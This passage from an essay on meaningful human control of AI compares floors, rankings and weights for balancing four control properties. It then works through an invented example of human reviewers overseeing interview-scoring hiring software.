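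The Delft group does not say where to set the floors, however, and any choice is partly arbitrary. If the floor is 60, a design that scores 59 fails although it is practically identical to one that scores 60. A team may also stop improving a property once it reaches the floor, which is one reason to agree with the experts who opposed a pass mark for human control. The most serious objection is that a floor can exclude a system that would be better than the one it replaces. A team should therefore measure the existing system in the same way before rejecting the new one.

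Strict rankings avoid the need for a common unit. The higher-ranked property always takes priority, so people can apply the rule quickly and predict its results. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) discuss the similar approach of letting one dominant aspect decide in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*. They credit it with simplicity but object that it leaves no room for a balanced solution. If traceability ranked first, for example, a slightly better log would justify any loss of the power to overrule. Rankings make most sense in emergencies, when there is no time to weigh the properties, as when a driver should steer away from a cyclist first and explain the decision later.

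Weights let a large gain in one property make up for a small loss in another. They also make a team's priorities explicit, so others can dispute them. But Sanderson and colleagues warn that the scores and weights can be subjective, especially for qualities that are hard to measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, justice and mercy have no common measure. On this view, no correct weights exist, and written principles do not solve the problem, because someone must still decide which one comes first in each case.

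This objection defeats the claim that some set of weights is correct, but weights can still usefully record what a team decided. The team can also vary them, and if one design comes out best under every set that anyone involved would defend, nobody needs to know the correct set. The four properties may also be easier to compare than Berlin's values, since all four are partly means to the same end of keeping people responsible. The moral reasons inside the operating domain are much more like Berlin's examples.

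A team cannot avoid the difficulty by ranking designs on each property and counting wins. Suppose three designs rank A, B, C on representation, B, C, A on authority and C, A, B on traceability. A beats B on two of the three properties, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no design wins overall. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method using only such rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

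Sanderson and colleagues also summarise six conditions from medical ethics for letting one principle override another:

- The favoured principle has the stronger justification.
- The override has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
- No morally better alternative exists.
- The override infringes the other principle as little as possible.
- The team minimises the harmful effects.
- The team treats the people affected impartially.

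These are good questions for a team to answer in writing before it trades one property for another. Teams may still answer them differently, for example if one gives priority to the worst-off applicants and another wants the greatest total benefit.

### Whether traceability should come first

A theory of responsibility could provide a less arbitrary ranking. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) questions whether the tracking condition helps determine who is responsible. If tracking does not help, a team might rank the traceability property, which supports tracing, above the domain property, which keeps the system responsive to moral reasons.

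Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which move a person to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but not a normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition concern people's ability to respond to good reasons. A person with an irresistible addiction, for example, acts on strong desires but cannot respond to the good reasons to stop.

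The argument about responsibility then has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone in the same circumstances. If the only reason to visit someone is that it would produce happiness, anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting has the same reason. A reason to visit someone because she is *my* mother is agent-relative. Under classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, so an operator and a designer have the same ones. A car that responds to those reasons responds to both people equally, so its responsiveness does not help determine which of them is responsible.

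Veluwenkamp identifies three options for supporters of meaningful human control. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would contradict many moral theories. They can make systems track motivating reasons, but they would then need a new justification for the tracking condition. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, letting tracing alone determine who is responsible.

This argument does not justify a lower floor for the domain property. Veluwenkamp still requires systems to track the relevant normative reasons, and a condition can be necessary for control without identifying the person to blame. Hiring software that perfectly recorded who approved each unfair rejection would still reject people unfairly. An explicit domain also helps with tracing. The argument affects only theories that treat all reasons as agent-neutral, but a recruiter who has promised an applicant a second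 look seems to have a reason that other recruiters lack.

Veluwenkamp's view is more useful after an accident, when investigators want to know who should answer for it. It gives designers little help in ranking the properties. Veluwenkamp also co-wrote the Delft paper that calls all four properties necessary.

### A method for testing them together

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* sets out a six-step method that a team can adapt for joint tests:

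1. Find a situation where the operator's reasons may conflict with the system's.
2. Decide which of the four properties matter there.
3. Choose the perceptions to ask people about.
4. Choose objective measurements and predict how they relate to those perceptions.
5. Run the experiment and analyse the results.
6. If necessary, revise the questions and measurements after reading participants' comments.

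Starting from a conflict is a good idea because easy situations would reveal little about control. But the driving experiment that introduced the method did not test the domain property, and its question about responsibility covered only the forward link. A team that wants to test all four properties must also check whether the system stays within its limits and whether an investigator can reconstruct the decisions.

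George and colleagues also acknowledge that their drivers always knew better than the automation. They recommend studying the opposite case, such as a car that detects something in the driver's blind spot. A team needs to test both cases, because a system that is very easy to override would do well in the first and might do badly in the second.

### The hiring case from start to finish

Suppose an employer wants to use the interview-scoring software from the Delft group's hiring case with all four properties in place. In this invented example, four reviewers with 20 hours each have a total of 4,800 minutes for 1,200 applicants.

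Eighty applicants have a speech condition or ask for a human assessment, so they are outside the software's domain. Reviewers assess them without the software, at 10 minutes each, which leaves 4,000 minutes of reviewer time. The software scores the other 1,120, passes 120 and rejects 1,000.

A full review of one scored file takes 8 minutes. The reviewer spends 2 minutes reading an explanation of the score, 4 watching the interview and deciding whether to overrule the software, and 2 writing down the reason. For 1,120 files that is 8,960 minutes, more than twice the time available. The three tasks are compatible, but they compete for the same time. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) describes this kind of conflict and recommends considering who gains and who loses. Here the employer saves on wages, while applicants bear most of the harm from a hurried review.

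Redesign reduces the reviewers' work considerably. They can skip the 120 applicants who passed, because someone will interview them in the next round. The system can automatically record the score, the software version and the parts of the interview that the reviewer watched, which reduces the writing to 1 minute. A full review now takes 7 minutes for each of 1,000 files, but the reviewers have only 4 minutes per file. On Mecacci and colleagues' approach, the employer should also ask who set the staffing budget and whether that person knew how it would affect the reviews. Suppose the budget stays the same for now.

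To set floors, the employer collects 100 interviews that an independent panel agrees the software wrongly rejected. It mixes them with sound rejections and limits how many sound rejections reviewers may overturn, so that they cannot pass by reversing everything. Reviewers must do each of the following in at least 60 of the 100 cases: identify what lowered the score (representation), reverse the rejection with immediate effect (authority), and leave a reason that an auditor can follow (traceability). They must do all three together in at least 50 cases. The domain floor allows no exceptions, because a simple check can prevent the software from scoring anyone outside its domain.

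Applicants' representatives should help set these figures, since a floor of 60 allows up to 40 wrong rejections in 100 to stand. The employer then tries three ways of using the 4 minutes:

| Design | Minutes for explanation / interview / reason | Cause identified | Rejection reversed | Usable reason | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | 2 / 1 / 1 | 90 | 35 | 85 | 70 |
| Interview first | 0.5 / 3 / 0.5 | 63 | 72 | 63 | 66 |
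| Log first | 0.5 / 1 / 2.5 | 62 | 30 | 97 | 63 |

Each method of choosing favours a different design. Equal weights favour the first, and a strict ranking with traceability at the top favours the third. The minimum thresholds exclude both designs because the reviewers in them reverse too few wrong rejections. These reviewers have the authority to overrule the software, but they don't have enough time to find out when they should.

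Only the interview-first design remains, so there is nothing to rank or weigh. But in the joint test, its reviewers identify the cause, reverse the rejection and leave a usable reason in only 41 of the 100 cases, so the employer should reject this design too. Many applicants get their rejections reversed without anyone recording a usable reason, and the software's engineers may therefore never learn that it penalises pauses. This problem would be easy to miss because the design has an explicit domain, an explanation for every score, reviewers who can overrule it and a complete log, and it passes every separate test.

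Suppose the employer then hires two more reviewers, which allows 6 minutes per file. Two designs now meet every floor, including the joint one. In the first, reviewers spend 4 minutes on the interview and reverse 82 of the 100 wrong rejections. In the second, they spend one of those minutes on the explanation instead. They reverse only 74, but identify the cause in 88 cases instead of 78.

The employer can reasonably weigh the two designs against each other because both are acceptable. The first helps more of the current applicants, while the second may help later ones if engineers use the explanations to correct the software. The employer should record which design it chose and why. If later tests go well, it could reduce the review in stages, as Utah does with AI prescriptions, as long as it repeats the joint test at each stage.

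The six reviewers would need 6,800 minutes, or about 113 hours. Assessing all 1,200 applicants without the software, at 10 minutes each, would take 200 hours, so the software would still save about 87 hours, down from 120 under the original budget. If the employer will not pay for the extra reviewers, it should not let the software reject anyone.

Before returning to purely human screening, though, the employer should test that too. Recruiters may also mark applicants down for a stammer and may leave no record of it. The comparison needs a random sample of applicants, because the software got all 100 test interviews wrong. If human screening is less fair and no easier to trace, the employer should improve it too, because keeping it unchanged would not protect applicants.
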